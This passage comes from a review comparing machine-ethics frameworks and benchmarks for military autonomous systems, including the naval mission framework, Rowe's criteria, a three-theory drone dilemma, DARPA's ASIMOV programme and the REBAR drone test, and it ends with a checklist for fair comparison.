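Brutzman and colleagues say only that the detail in Berreby's answer set programs "may degrade" their intelligibility to commanders. This is plausible, but nobody had tested it on commanders. The format of the rules made no significant difference in the experiments by Siu's group, so a diagram is not necessarily easier to check. A fair test would also give readers the documents that explain the graph's conditions, because readers can't predict what the robot will do from the graph alone.

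The criticism of reward-based methods is right about ethics shaping but not about constrained planners. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein had made headway with those. Calling the naval framework's guarantee "absolute" and the constrained planner's missing exaggerates the difference, because the naval framework's guarantee holds only if the robot notices the breach in time, and the planner's holds only in its model of the world.

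Analogical reasoning has a more serious problem. Brutzman and colleagues cite work by Joseph Blass and Kenneth Forbus on how a program should store and retrieve moral cases. An earlier program, MoralDM, compared each new case with every stored one. This avoids missing the closest case but becomes impractical with a very large library. A search robot with a few hundred cases could use this method.

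However, the closest case may be the wrong one. A program that matched signals would retrieve a warship when given the naval group's hospital ship and its false signals, and perhaps also the warship's permission to attack. A team can measure this danger by removing known cases from the library one at a time and counting how often the program retrieves the right principle for each. It can also make the robot ask an officer when no stored case is close, but this won't help with a decoy that closely resembles a stored case.

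### The case for the naval framework

The naval group has stronger evidence for usability than for expressiveness. It tested earlier versions of its software at sea on Phoenix and Aries, whereas Nashed's group, like Wu and Lin, tested its methods in simulation, and Berreby's group worked with written dilemmas. Sea trials show that the software works with a real vehicle, its batteries, its sonar and its limited computers. The developers have also worked on the design since the 1990s, so they have had time to find problems.

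The group's public tools include five example missions and a 120 MB archive of the whole project. In December 2020 Jon Cefalu, who was not one of the 2022 authors, demonstrated a Python program that exhaustively tests variations of a mission and detects loops. Cefalu also connected the pirate mission to a text adventure game based on the language model GPT-3. The game's replies were sometimes outlandish but produced situations to explore. It is a good sign that someone else could build on the mission language, although nobody has reported how many hours it took.

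The trials didn't cover the newest parts of the framework, such as the separate response to an ethical constraint. In a September 2020 briefing, the group said that large-scale testing in realistic simulators, certification in the field, and review by commanders "(not just engineers)" should come next. The claim about relevance therefore depends on the software's resemblance to a ship's chain of command. That resemblance is a good reason for a navy to try the framework, but a much weaker reason for a hospital or a coastguard to prefer it.

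The evidence for provability is also thinner than the summary suggests. The 2022 abstract refers to "queried proofs of ethical correctness", but the mission queries on the project page list the goals and their branches, find the starting goal, and look for goals that follow themselves. The page describes queries that check whether a mission includes the necessary ethical constraints as future work. The ontology's built-in restrictions check only that a plan agrees with the vehicles' recorded capabilities.

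Brutzman and colleagues wrote a short symposium paper and were open about their assumptions and their trouble with OWL. Their comparison is a good list of questions to ask about the rival frameworks, but a buyer shouldn't use it as a ranking.

### Comparing methods by how well they explain themselves

Rowe (2022), in *The comparative ethics of artificial-intelligence methods for military applications*, made a broader comparison at the same school, covering nine families of methods, from logical inference and planning to neural networks. Rowe lists seven criteria for assessing them: accuracy in classification, accuracy of numerical results, speed, storage, robustness to errors in the input, ability to explain results, and similarity to human reasoning.

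Rowe ranks explanation as the most important way to make military software more ethical, ahead of measures such as testing or looking for bias. Neural networks do badly by this standard because their calculations are too complex to explain, and long chains of if-then rules cause similar problems. If a method acts when a number crosses a threshold, someone has to justify the threshold, for example by arguing that a 0.6 probability of killing a civilian is acceptable.

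A team could test the claim about answer set programming by counting the steps a commander would have to follow in each framework's explanation of the same decisions. A mission graph might need one arrow and a sentence about the constraint, while a causal program might need twenty rules. Rowe also recommends letting users ask "why" about a single conclusion, which would show them only the relevant steps and reduce the difference.

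Rowe also warns that involving a human in a decision doesn't always make a system more ethical. People can have less information than the software, and they tend to predict what they have seen before, which is dangerous when an enemy is trying to deceive them. This weakens the naval group's case for asking a commander, since an officer who has seen many warships and no decoys could also misidentify the hospital ship.

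Rowe ran no experiment and didn't score the methods on the seven measures. The measures leave out expressiveness, proof and ease of development, but they include robustness and speed, which the naval criteria lack. Rowe also judges families of methods without promoting a particular product.

### One dilemma under three ethical theories

*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) compares ethical theories by applying them to the same case. An allied drone has orders to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before the drone can do so, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory in danger, or it can destroy the launcher and let the missile harm the civilians.

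The researchers wrote the facts once and used three theories to judge both choices. The utilitarian model compares outcomes, the duty-based model evaluates the nature of the decision, and the third applies the doctrine of double effect.

| Choice | Utilitarian, people ranked above goods | Duty-based | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
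| Destroy the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on how harms and goods are compared |

Without the ranking of people above goods, the utilitarian model gives no verdict. The duty-based model accepts both choices because the researchers labelled both as good. Double effect rejects blocking the missile because the loss of the drone is a harm used as the means of saving people. The smart home kept its lamps off for the same reason. Bonnemains and colleagues question the drone result, since people might well expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life.

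Under the same theory and the same facts, whether destroying the launcher passes depends on how the proportionality rule is written, a detail that a reader could easily miss. The researchers assume that the harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. One version of the rule requires every harm to be proportionate to at least one good, and destroying the launcher passes because of the factory. Another requires every good to have at least one harm proportionate to it, and destroying the launcher fails because of the drone.

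Unlike the 2022 paper, this comparison uses a shared task. Its authors also list judgements of their own that affected the result, including which facts to record, which are good or bad, how to rank them, and what counts as proportionate. But the same three people modelled all the theories, they tested only one drone dilemma, and the program treated every outcome as certain.

Bonnemains and colleagues also compared ethical theories rather than frameworks. They kept the language the same, so a difference in the verdict came from the theory or from how they modelled it. To compare frameworks, a team has to keep the norms the same and change the language. If both change, nobody can tell which caused a difference.

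### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, is paying for a third kind of comparison. It would score the behaviour of whole autonomous weapons, regardless of the framework they use. The programme is called ASIMOV but is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*.

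DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited proposals for two 12-month phases. Contractors had to break down the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things that a simulator can measure. A separate government team would test the benchmarks, and advisers on ethics, law and society would comment on them. The results would take the form of autonomy readiness levels, modelled on the levels engineers use to rate a technology's maturity.

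DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks themselves. Coverage, the share of test situations a benchmark can score correctly, had a target of 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. Repeatability, the share of slightly varied tests that get the same score, had targets of 68% and 95%. The 2022 comparison has nothing equivalent, since nobody has checked whether another group would reach the same verdicts.

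In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Three publications by people at these contractors or their partners show how difficult it is.

In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a number for legal compliance and optional letters for conduct that goes further. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum, and higher numbers mean it exceeds the minimum. The letter A, for example, stands for trying to reduce civilian harm even if this hinders the mission somewhat. Because the letters are separate, honourable conduct can't make up for an illegal attack. The researchers describe the method but don't report test results.

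In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) assume that good measures of ethical qualities already exist and ask how a simulator should weight them without stopping to ask a person. They argue that a measure should get less weight if its variance is similar for every course of action.

Their first formula does the opposite. Suppose two courses of action have the same variance in risk to troops, 0.04, but variances in harm to civilians of 0.09 and 0.01. The formula uses entropy, which is highest when the two actions have equal shares of the variance, so risk to troops gets an entropy of 1 and harm to civilians about 0.47. Dividing each entropy by their total gives weights of 68% and 32%, although the researchers' argument favours giving more weight to harm to civilians.

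Akay and colleagues say that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. That makes sense for choosing between options, but a commander also has to decide whether any of them is acceptable. A fixed limit on casualties would deal with this, and no automatic weight can replace it, even with a corrected formula.

**A test of a simulated drone.** *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026) reports the most recent results. DARPA funded the research. Some of the researchers work at Kitware, one of the seven ASIMOV contractors, and others work at Duality, whose simulator the team used. Duality AI (2025) had announced that it was supporting Kitware and another contractor in ASIMOV.

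Diller and colleagues broke the five principles down into 135 measurable observations and tested a drone that searches for military targets and reports them. Across 215 simulated set-ups, it recognised objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near civilians when it should have held back, even in set-ups rated as low difficulty, and an ordinary test of mission success would have missed this failure. They concluded that the drone should not be deployed where bystanders are likely.

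In one of the paper's examples, three observations have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, and a drone's score is the lowest difficulty among those it passes. A drone that passes all three scores 30 with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest one, it scores 50 with 67% confidence. Averaging the two runs gives 40 with 83% confidence, so the failure raised the score. Quoting the score without the confidence could therefore make a worse drone look better.

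Difficulty ratings can mislead too, because the benchmark gives a scene the rating of its easiest feature. In the vehicle-recognition example, a scene in noon sunlight is rated easy even in thick fog and heavy rain. This is cautious when the drone passes, since it gets little credit, but when the drone fails, a low rating doesn't show that the scene was easy. The drone's failures near bystanders still matter, but some of those scenes could have been hard.

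Diller and colleagues tested one drone, using software they had put together themselves, and didn't report coverage or repeatability. They say that preparing the measurements takes a lot of expert work, and that a simulator can't test whether a physical off switch works. REBAR can show that a system behaves badly, but not whether its framework, its cameras or its norms caused the problem. To compare frameworks this way, a team would have to put each one into the same drone with the same sensors and norms.

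### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Give every framework the same norms, from a list that none of the builders chose. If one framework may assume that the plan has settled all conflicts, let the others assume it too. Count the documents and software that each framework needs in addition to its rules.
2. Have outsiders score every framework on every criterion. At least two should work separately, and the comparison should say how often they agreed.
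3. Name the readers by role and number, and describe what they had to do. A claim about commanders needs commanders who have read the rules and predicted what the machine will do.
4. Report the failures of every framework, including the authors' own: norms that nobody could express, proofs that didn't finish, faults that readers missed, and trials in which the machine broke a norm.
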